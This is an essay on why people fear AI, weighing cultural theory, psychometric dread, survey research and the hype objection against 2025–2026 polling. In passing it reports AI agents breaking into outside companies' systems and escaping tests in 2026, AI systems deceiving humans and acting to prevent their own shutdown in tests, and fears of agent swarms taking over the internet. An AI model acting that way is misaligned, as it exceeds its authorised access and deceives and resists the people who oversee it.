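Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, made the first serious attempt to test the theory in the early 1990s. Dake used two surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland, and picked out statements that seemed to express each worldview. Egalitarians were expected to agree that the world needs a "fairness revolution", individualists that the most able rise to the top, and hierarchists that they are for their country, right or wrong. A fatalism scale came later, with statements such as "Cooperating with others rarely works". The results broadly matched the theory. Egalitarians were more worried about technology and the environment, hierarchists about social deviance, and individualists about the economy.

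A serious weakness of Dake's scales is that the same person can score high on worldviews that are supposed to be incompatible. When Marris and colleagues used a version of the scales in the English city of Norwich, only 14% of respondents scored above the midpoint on just one worldview, and most held a mixture. Scores on the hierarchist and individualist scales were also strongly correlated, although the two worldviews differ on how much authority people should accept.

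Some of Dake's worldview questions also ask about the same concerns they are meant to explain. Three of the eight egalitarian statements that Kahan reproduces describe racial injustice, the misuse of expert knowledge and American interference abroad as very serious problems. All three topics also appear in Dake's list of 36 social concerns, which the worldviews were supposed to predict. Someone who calls racial injustice a serious problem in both places has only answered consistently, which doesn't show how worldviews affect fear.

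Kahan and his colleagues replaced these scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to equality, and the other from individualism to what they call communitarianism, the belief that society should look after its members. People rate their agreement with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and their two scores place them at a point on a map. Nobody can be both a hierarchist and an egalitarian on this measure, because scoring higher on one means scoring lower on the other.

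Kahan's version, cultural cognition, also explains differently why worldviews affect fear. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs support their way of life. Critics of this kind of explanation object that a belief may be useful to a community without anyone adopting it for that reason. Kahan instead looks for a cause in individual psychology. In the case of AI, that cause might be the wish for social approval. One citizen's opinion has almost no effect on whether AI kills everyone, but it can affect whether that citizen's friends think them sensible. People therefore have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right, and may interpret the evidence to fit the group's view.

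Kahan leaves fatalists out of his scheme. Douglas put them where group is low and grid is high, but Kahan says he has never understood why that combination should make anyone a fatalist. He instead puts the American cowboy there, someone who resents outside interference but runs his own ranch by strict rank. Such a person would dismiss warnings about the climate and worry a good deal about moral decline.

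Some cultural theorists reject the idea that individuals have worldviews of their own. Steve Rayner argued that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people "flit like butterflies from context to context". On this view, an engineer might think like an individualist at an AI company and like an egalitarian at a parents' meeting. A survey would record only one of these outlooks. Kahan doubts Rayner's account and proposes testing it by moving people at random between institutions to see whether their fears change. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this.

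### How much do worldviews explain?

Before their survey, Marris and colleagues wrote down 25 predictions about how particular worldviews would relate to fear of particular dangers. Eighteen were correct, three showed no relationship, and four showed the opposite of the predicted relationship. The test was a little generous, because the researchers measured risk in five ways and counted a prediction as successful if any one of the five results was statistically significant. But even with five attempts per prediction, chance alone should have produced only about three successes.

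The theory predicted that hierarchists would worry about the ozone layer, since scientists and governments had been warning about it for years, but they worried less than others did. Marris and colleagues suggest that this was because experts had contradicted one another in public, or because their survey had not properly separated hierarchists from individualists. Experts disagree about AI too, so hierarchists may not become frightened of it just because prominent scientists are.

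Egalitarians worried about genetic engineering, as predicted, but unexpectedly so did hierarchists, apparently because many respondents were thinking of human reproduction rather than crops. AI is at least as vague a term, so two people who say they fear it may have different technologies in mind.

The relationships were also weak. Worldviews explained at most 14% of the variance in how people in Norwich rated any danger. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris found a maximum of 6% in a representative French sample of 1,022 people. Sjöberg put the usual figure at about 5% in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996). Xue and colleagues also found modest effects in a 2014 meta-analysis of many such surveys. They had expected fatalists to be indifferent to risk, but fatalists tended to fear natural hazards.

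Cultural theorists could reply that Europeans were answering questions designed for Americans. To address this, Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's original questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated the 36 concerns from Dake's work and 51 technological and environmental risks.

| What Sjöberg used to predict the answers | Variance explained in concerns (%) | Variance explained in risk ratings (%) |
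|---|---|---|
| Dake's three worldview scales | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Political attitudes | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Trust in officials | 23.1 | 2.6 |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction and a tendency to rate everything high | 35.7 | 47.9 |
| The same, plus Dake's scales | 39.5 | 48.7 |

With a sample of 141 people, three scales of random numbers would be expected to explain about 2% of the variance by chance, so 3.4% is little more than chance would produce. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory was wrong.

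Trust did not do much better than worldviews in this study. It explained much of the variation in people's concerns, but for those Sjöberg had also asked how well officials were handling each problem, and someone who thinks a problem is serious is likely to think officials have handled it badly. For the risk ratings, he used only people's average trust across all the problems, which explained 2.6% of the variation, less than worldviews did. The best predictor of how people rated one risk was how they rated all the others. Neither theory accounts for people who worry about everything or prefer the high end of a scale.

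In defence of cultural theory, Marris and colleagues point out that 77 of the 260 correlations they calculated between worldviews and risks were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 13, and that most fitted the theory. Sjöberg answers that weak correlations can easily come from factors researchers did not control for, such as gender or education.

Another defence is that the scales are crude and a better measure would reveal a stronger relationship. When Sjöberg corrected the European results for the scales' unreliability, the variance explained rose, but only from 5% to 7%. Kahan replies that the statements have to suit the country. A Swede may attach no particular meaning to a complaint about "welfare cheats", so the answer reveals little about the Swede's worldview. That may explain some of the European failures, but it does not explain the Fresno result.

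The most promising reply is that cultural theory was always about political conflict, and that the people who fight over a technology are not typical members of the public. The American researchers Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed elite groups, including military leaders and journalists, and found that two measures of ideology explained more than 40% of the variance in how dangerous they thought nuclear power was. In Fresno, political attitudes explained about 5% of the variance in people's concern about nuclear power. Sjöberg suspects that elites disagree more than the public does, and that Rothman and Lichter's measure of risk was itself rather political. Even so, worldviews could matter a great deal among the politicians, executives and campaigners who argue about AI, and much less among the general public.

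Besides predicting individual answers, cultural theory may help explain how groups come to trust or distrust the institutions that create and regulate risks. Tansey and O'Riordan treat it this way in *Cultural Theory and Risk* and conclude that it is still valuable. The Norwich survey gives this some support. People with hierarchist views were more likely to trust the government and scientists, while egalitarians were less likely to trust companies. Individualists trusted companies, as expected, but they also trusted the government, which the theory does not predict. These correlations were again modest, so worldviews can account for only part of people's distrust.

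### A test on AI in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In May 2021 they asked 3,524 American adults about individualism and egalitarianism, using Kahan's scales, and about general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, a dislike of new technology. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

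The researchers first tried to predict these answers from characteristics such as age, income and political orientation and, for the last three questions, from how beneficial people thought AI was. They then let the four values influence the predictions directly and checked how much the predictions improved.

| Attitude | Variance explained without the values (%) | With the values (%) |
|---|---|---|
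| AI will benefit me | 13 | 27 |
| AI will benefit society | 11 | 26 |
| People should use AI | 46 | 47 |
| AI needs careful management | 9 | 24 |
| The government should regulate AI | 8 | 20 |

An improvement of 15 percentage points for benefit to society is far larger than any change in Fresno. Support for using AI was the one attitude that hardly changed, because people who expect benefits from a technology want to use it, and the researchers had already accounted for expected benefits.

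But cultural theory can't account for the whole improvement, because only two of the four values come from it. One of the four statements in the techno-scepticism scale is that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives. Agreeing with this is close to saying that one distrusts companies' motives. Another is that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", which is nearly a general version of the fear of losing control of AI. If techno-scepticism accounts for most of the improvement, the result is unsurprising, because people who distrust companies and fear technology in general are likely to have a low opinion of AI too.

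Individualists were more favourable to AI, as the theory predicts. Egalitarians also expected more personal benefit from AI and tended to be more willing to see it used, although their suspicion of large companies should have made them less favourable. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may see automated systems as fairer than the human hierarchies they replace.

The wording of the questions may also help explain why two opposed values, individualism and egalitarianism, were both associated with a favourable view of AI, and why risk-averse people were more supportive too. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. All the statements about individualism and egalitarianism expressed support for those values, so these people would score high on both, and might then agree that AI is a good thing. This tendency cannot be the full explanation, since people who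 agreed with the techno-sceptical statements were less favourable to AI. The results also changed little when the researchers removed respondents who had not been paying attention.

The strangest result was that egalitarians among the public supported autonomous weapons more than other people did, while among 425 master's students on AI courses, most of whom worked in technology, egalitarians supported them less. Researchers and technology workers had campaigned against such weapons for years, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues think that the campaign may not have reached the public. This fits cultural cognition rather well, because people do not know what a value such as equality implies about an unfamiliar machine until somebody they identify with makes the connection for them.

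The survey also suggests that values affect opinions about who should control AI, not only about the technology itself. Older and more conservative people were less keen on both AI and government regulation of it. If people simply wanted protection from what they feared, those who disliked AI more should have wanted more regulation. Conservatives did favour AI for predicting crime and for weapons, as one would expect of people who worry about order and defence.

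None of this is evidence about extinction, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about benefits and policies. They also asked these questions eighteen months before ChatGPT was released. In their statistical model, they assumed that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse. That is plausible for a lifelong belief in equality, but less so for techno-scepticism, which a frightening story about AI could easily increase.

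### Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an American website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. These included job losses, deepfakes, authoritarian control and superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans that might harm humanity). Travis M. found in *Study Report* that political outlook did not predict people's average level of concern. Twelve characteristics, including age, income, education, religion and three measures of political outlook, together explained only 8% of the variance in concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more worried.

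Conservatives and progressives differed on two of the 16 problems. Conservatives were less worried about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). These are the two items most directly about equality, so the pattern fits cultural theory, but politics explained only about 5% of the variance in the first and under 3% in the second. Concern about superintelligence had no noticeable relationship with politics. Spirituality was the only characteristic linked to it, and explained about 4% of the variance.

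A survey of 403 people can easily miss a correlation below about 0.14. But if politics had explained 5% of the variance in fear of superintelligence, as worldviews typically do for other dangers in Europe, the correlation would have been about 0.22 and the survey would very probably have detected it. The better objection is that Clearer Thinking did not measure worldviews. A scale from progressive to conservative puts individualists who resent authority at the same end as hierarchists who exercise it. If the individualists dismissed the danger of superintelligence and the hierarchists feared it, their answers could cancel out.

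In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one problem with AI also tended to worry about the rest. All 16 concerns were positively correlated, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Sjöberg had found something similar in Fresno. According to cultural theory, people fear selectively and play down the dangers that would embarrass their own side. If so, individualists should have been more worried than others about authoritarian control and less worried about inequality. Instead, respondents seem to have differed mostly in how worried they were about AI in general.

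Knowledge did not explain the differences either. People who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned, and those who read a detailed description of each problem were about as worried as those who read one sentence. Concern may depend on values as much as on facts, as Travis M. suggests, but the values Clearer Thinking measured explained very little. Most participants may simply have made up their minds already.

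The economics of AI appears to be more divisive. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues. They sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to give workers retraining and other help adapting. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

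This need not conflict with Clearer Thinking's results. Parties have argued about unions, wages and regulation for generations, so their supporters can apply a familiar position to AI without new guidance. But no party has a traditional position on superintelligence, so voters have had few ways to learn what people like them think about it. This may be why conservatives and progressives were about equally worried in 2025.

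If cultural cognition is correct, that agreement could disappear quickly. Party loyalty already affects how much confidence Americans have in the government to regulate AI, and people took sides over Covid-19 vaccines within months of their arrival. The split would depend on how politicians presented the danger, even if the technical evidence was the same. Egalitarians would find AI catastrophe easier to believe if politicians described it as the work of reckless billionaires, while individualists would find it easier to dismiss if it was presented as a reason for federal licensing. A warning about a hostile foreign power or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would appeal more to hierarchists.

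## The view that people respond to the danger itself

People may fear AI simply because they have heard that it is dangerous and believe it, rather than because of distrust or worldview. On this view, they think poorly of AI companies partly because of the same facts. Reuters reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* that OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, and that neither company knew about it at first. Readers of that story learned that an AI system can break out of a test and that a leading developer had failed to notice, which gave them grounds to fear the technology more and trust the company less. A pollster would then find fear and distrust together in these readers, although neither had caused the other.

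To explain the whole link between fear and distrust, what people have learned about AI would have to correlate strongly with both. If that learning were the only link, the correlation between fear and distrust would be the product of their separate correlations with it. Sjöberg's typical figure for trust and perceived risk, 10% of the variance, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 in size. To produce that on its own, learning would have to correlate at about 0.55 with both fear and distrust (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.3), and few things that pollsters measure predict fear of AI that well.

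### Dread and unfamiliarity

Much of the theory behind this view comes from early work by the American psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff. In the late 1970s, they and their colleagues began asking people to rate hazards, including nuclear power, handguns and bicycles, on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Researchers call this the psychometric model and have since applied it to gene technology, climate change and many other subjects (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, *Misalignments in AI Perception*).

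Slovic and Fischhoff found that many of these qualities tended to occur together. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once, and affects people who did not choose the risk. A hazard seems unfamiliar when it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects, or when scientists know little about it. Dread mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

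An AI catastrophe has nearly all of these qualities, and most of them would remain even if the most honest and competent company were in charge. Superhuman AI would still be new, and a mistake could still kill everyone. The respected independent inspector imagined earlier would reduce fear only if people thought inspection made AI easier to control.

Slovic later argued that people also treat an accident as a signal. A train crash with many deaths may cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country, because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

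The psychometric model explains differences between hazards better than differences between people. Researchers usually average ratings across people, so they can explain why a typical person fears nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one American fears AI and her neighbour does not. Dread is also close to fear, so it is unsurprising that dread ratings predict fear.

Learning about AI could calm people as well as frighten them, which is a further difficulty for the view that people fear AI because they have learned about it. If unfamiliarity is frightening, reading about AI should make people calmer by making it more familiar. But a hazard can be unknown to the public, to scientists or to both, and readers may also discover that AI's own engineers cannot fully explain how it works.

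### Do people who know more fear more?

The best-known evidence that people respond to the danger itself comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned the survey, and the polling firm Bryson Gillette carried it out. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorts respondents into three groups by how many of 16 questions about current AI they answered correctly. High scorers got at least 12 right, and low scorers got at most 7.

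| Share who agreed (%) | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| So is the chance that AI becomes impossible to control | 77 | 66 | 52 |
| Advanced AI is very likely to do humanity significant harm without proper safeguards | 67 | 52 | 30 |
| Ending scarcity is a good reason to build superhuman AI | 71 | 67 | 54 |

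The deficit model predicts the reverse of the first three rows. High scorers were also rather distrustful, with 26% saying they would trust no one for guidance on AI safety. One would expect this if knowledge made people both more afraid and less trusting.

The campaign group's involvement matters more for how the quiz was scored than for how the survey was worded. Before the questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description that mentioned both its possible benefits and its risks. But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents gave the credited answer on deception, and fewer still on shutdown. Both answers are correct, since researchers have seen AI systems do these things in tests, and a defender of the survey could argue that this is the most relevant knowledge to test. Yet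 people who already fear AI for some other reason will also tend to give these answers. Fear may therefore have raised some people's scores, and two extra points would be enough to turn a moderate score of 10 into a high score of 12.

Anyone with the raw data could check this by repeating the analysis without the two questions. The problem probably does not explain the whole result, because respondents also earned points for knowing what AI could not do, such as feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Respondents who believed every alarming story about AI would have lost points on those questions.

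Low scorers were also less inclined to call anything a good reason, perhaps because the subject did not interest them. Comparing the two groups' answers on risks and on benefits helps allow for this. Across the survey's six risks of superhuman AI, high scorers were on average 25 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see a good reason not to build it. Across the six benefits, they were 8 points more likely to see a good reason to build it. That leaves about 17 points that a general lack of interest does not explain. For what the survey called expert-level AI, which only matches skilled professionals, the two gaps were 18 and 11 points, leaving only 7, so high scorers stood out mainly in their view of superhuman AI.

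The gap between 79% and 48% is also weaker evidence than it appears. Most respondents were in the middle group, so group membership explains only about 4% of the variance in answers about extinction, a correlation of about 0.2. Even if quiz scores predicted distrust perfectly, this shared cause would produce a correlation of only about 0.2 between distrust and fear, below the usual 0.3. A 16-question quiz measures knowledge crudely, so the true correlation between knowledge and answers about extinction may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain the usual link between distrust and fear.

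Other measures of knowledge give different results. Bryson Gillette found that 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development of AI, as did 52% of those who worked in AI. The figure was 39% among low scorers. Some self-described experts may overrate their knowledge, and people who work in AI have a financial reason to view it favorably.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in March 2026 how much they knew about AI, those who felt they knew more were more likely to be very concerned:

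| Feels they know | Very concerned (%) | Very or somewhat concerned (%) | Very excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50 | 79 | 12 |
| A good amount | 39 | 83 | 7 |
| Just some | 35 | 83 | 4 |
| Hardly anything | 31 | 70 | 3 |

The top row describes only about 200 people. They were the most likely to be very concerned and the most likely to be very excited, so feeling well informed seems to go with strong opinions of both kinds. If we count everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, only the group that knew hardly anything stands out.

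People who use AI seem to fear it more. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so the non-users were not simply calmer people. But age may explain much of the difference, because adults under 30 have generally been quicker to take up AI and were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

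AI specialists are, on average, less worried about AI than the public, which is hard to explain if knowledge of AI causes fear. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of them. The experts thought these developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more useful. In judging whether a development was good or bad overall, the public gave risks half as much weight as benefits, while experts gave risks a third as much weight as benefits. However, most of the 71 items have nothing to do with catastrophe, and the researchers analysed the risk that people saw to themselves, not to humanity.

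A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer of the 1,321 who replied to that question was 5%, well below the figure of about 15% that Rethink Priorities found for extinction among the American public. But the researchers' mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Even a 5% chance of the end of humanity would justify a great deal of fear. The surveys suggest that concern rises as people go from knowing almost nothing to knowing something, then falls among those who build the technology. It is hard to tell from any survey whether the researchers are calmer because they know more or because they chose this career.

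### What warnings do to the people who read them

The link between knowledge and concern in these surveys could arise because frightened people read more about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) avoided this problem by using three experiments on 10,800 people. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about harms it already does, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

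Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, contrary to what some critics of such warnings had predicted. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

The headlines therefore changed how much people feared AI while the same companies and governments remained in charge of it, which supports the view that people respond to what they learn. But false headlines might have worked just as well, so the experiments do not show that people's fear depends on how dangerous AI actually is. Someone who thinks that people judge a danger by who is in charge could also reply that participants believed the headlines because they trusted the press. To test this, researchers would have to present the same warning from sources that people trust to different degrees.

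In a small study at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them.

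The participants chose to attend, and there was no comparison group. The speaker is also one of the study's two authors, and some participants may have given higher estimates because they felt he wanted them to. Before the talk, people who had already heard a great deal about the case for AI catastrophe gave no higher estimates than those who had heard little, which may be the study's most useful result. If arguments like Soares's had a lasting effect, the people who had heard more should have started higher. Either the effect fades, or people who read widely also come across good replies.

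### Public opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, AI agents entered real outside systems several times, including in the OpenAI escape. If people respond to the danger itself, these incidents should have frightened them. Slovic's idea of accidents as signals leads to the same prediction, since AI is unfamiliar and the agents did things nobody intended. Yet in Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

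Other pollsters have also repeated questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) uses interviews from May, before the incidents. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that a growing share of respondents thought President Trump had handled AI poorly.

| What respondents said | Earlier (%) | Later (%) | Incidents in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
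| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44 (April 2025) | 55 (March 2026) | No |
| The same (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55 (March 2026) | 53 (September 2026) | Yes |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31 (2025) | 39 (May 2026) | No |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36 (August 2026) | 39 (September 2026) | Some |
| Trump has handled AI poorly (UMass Poll) | 50 (March 2026) | 57 (September 2026) | Yes |

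Opinion of AI clearly worsened before the incidents and hardly moved after them. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample polls. Interviews for three of them ended before July, and negative views already outnumbered positive ones in all three.

The wording of Quinnipiac's question may explain why the results did not change. It asked about people's "day-to-day lives", and an AI agent that breaks into a distant company's computers does not affect most people's. Someone could become much more afraid for human survival and still give the same answer. Quinnipiac asked about survival in September but not in March, so nobody can say whether that fear rose.

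Another possibility is that the news confirmed what people already believed. Those who were sure that AI would be harmful had little reason to change their minds when it did harm, so the incidents should have affected mainly people who had been optimistic or undecided. Those two groups made up 45% of Quinnipiac's sample in March, so the figure had room to rise. Or the incidents may have frightened people while something else, such as a useful new chatbot, reassured them. The flat trend is compatible with all these explanations, but it does not support the idea that fear closely follows events.

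The earlier 11-point rise in expectations of harm is easier to reconcile with the view that people respond to AI itself. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Over the same period, Quinnipiac found that the share who said businesses were not open enough about how they use AI stayed close to 76%. Expectations of harm therefore rose without a matching rise in that kind of distrust, which counts against the view that distrust drives fear. Dissatisfaction with the government did grow, however, as the share who said it was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

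Gallup's figures seem to give more support to a link with trust. In the year to May 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 8 points, and the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Both changes were larger among adults under 30, whose trust fell from 30% to 20% while their expectation of harm rose from 36% to 47%. In the previous two years, attitudes to AI had improved and trust had risen. But something else, such as young people's difficulty in finding work, could have caused both the fear and the distrust.

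If the UMass result reflects the incidents, they changed people's views of those in charge rather than of the technology. That would suggest that distrust can increase without making people expect more harm. But Americans may have rated Trump lower on AI because they thought less of him in general. The Reuters/Ipsos rise fits better with a response to danger, although it could be chance. People inside AI companies also issued public warnings in September, and respondents may have been reacting to those rather than to the escapes.

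There is hardly any trend data on concern about catastrophe in particular. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found a much higher 73%, but its softer wording was easier to agree with. YouGov's result was unusually stable when the survey changed. YouGov asked the question twice that month, and the second survey dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern was 46% both times. Repeating YouGov's question word for word would be the best test now available of whether concern has changed.

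In October 2026, after most of the incidents, a poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several dangers of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Job losses have long dominated public worry about AI, so the higher figure for hacking suggests that people had noticed that agents had just been caught doing it. They do not seem to have concluded that extinction was equally likely. Without the same questions from before July, however, nobody can tell how much the incidents contributed.

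This view has more trouble explaining the partisan gap, because Democrats and Republicans heard about the same escaped agents. ABC News reported that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap narrows when pollsters ask whether catastrophe is possible. In the Politico poll that Landymore reported, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The 17% who were almost certain of it came equally from both groups. Labow reported that similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority. The evidence about AI may have persuaded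 people in both parties that catastrophe is possible, while their politics still affects how large they think the risk is.

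## The view that distrust makes people dismiss warnings of catastrophe

A company that sells a dangerous product usually plays the danger down, so customers who distrust the company tend to be more afraid of the product. AI is unusual because several of the people who build it warn that it could kill everyone. Someone who distrusts them may expect them to handle the technology badly and become more afraid, or may take the warning for a sales pitch and become less afraid. (Some people who distrusted health authorities dismissed warnings about Covid-19 in a similar way.)

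These warnings grew louder in September 2026. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development. Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that slowing down would be worth the downsides. But AI companies were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, so critics suspect either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026).

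### Fear as advertising

The hype objection is the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products or to win favourable rules. The journalist Brian Merchant made an early version of it in his March 2023 column *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*. His main point, which Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes, is that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. A manager who reads that a model might overthrow humanity will probably assume that it can also do routine office work.

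Many critics on the left add that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. In 2026, the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* summarized the critics' case that the warnings distract the public, raise share prices and encourage the idea that regulators must stand aside. Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that doomsday stories frighten lawmakers into passing laws that free the companies from oversight.

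These critics think AI is harmful, and one of them could tell a pollster both that AI does far more harm than good and that the risk of extinction is nonsense. Such a person's distrust redirects fear from extinction to other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide some evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, since headlines about catastrophe did not make participants less concerned about those harms. But lawmakers have less time than survey respondents and could still neglect one problem for the other.

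The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the objection in *Dear AI Companies* by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He says that if AI companies believe their own warnings, they should stop building immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

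The dilemma is a strong criticism of how the companies behave, but it does not settle whether the danger is real. People often keep doing things they sincerely believe are harmful, especially when they expect a rival to do the same more carelessly.

The left is also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI in 2026, and Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to criticizing it.

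### Trump's "hoax" and the objection on the right

On 14 September 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage that day and agreed that there was too much alarm.

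Trump's allies in Silicon Valley had already been saying that the panic was manufactured. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming election and with competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

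Left and right both call the fear manufactured, but they distrust different people. Merchant and Bender suspect companies of chasing profit. Sacks suspects political opponents and the organizations that fund them, and Trump put AI risk on the same list as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. An American who has never thought about AI companies could reject the warnings just because they resemble other claims Trump has called hoaxes.

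A voter who accepts the word "hoax" from Trump is also trusting him. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Anyone reassured by that is judging the danger by who is in charge of AI, as in the first explanation for public fear. Distrust of the companies may have little to do with their reaction.

Trump's tone later softened. In a CBS interview in November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, provided the guardrails did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Saying that the risks can be managed implies that he accepts they exist. But the change was smaller than it looks, because Trump was not against some guardrails on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, according to Duster's *Trump warns against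 slowing down AI* (2026).

### The reply from Lovely and others

In December 2024, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, published the fullest reply to the hype objection, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Lovely argues that if fear of extinction sold AI, the technology firms with the most to gain would be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of a large technology firm to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Amazon's Jeff Bezos thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Huang, whose company had gained the most from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven.

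This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the claim that particular companies exaggerate, because their interests differ. A young company that needs investors may gain by seeming to hold world-changing power, while Microsoft has to reassure cautious corporate customers. Lovely's list is also dated. By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight, and Microsoft had published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

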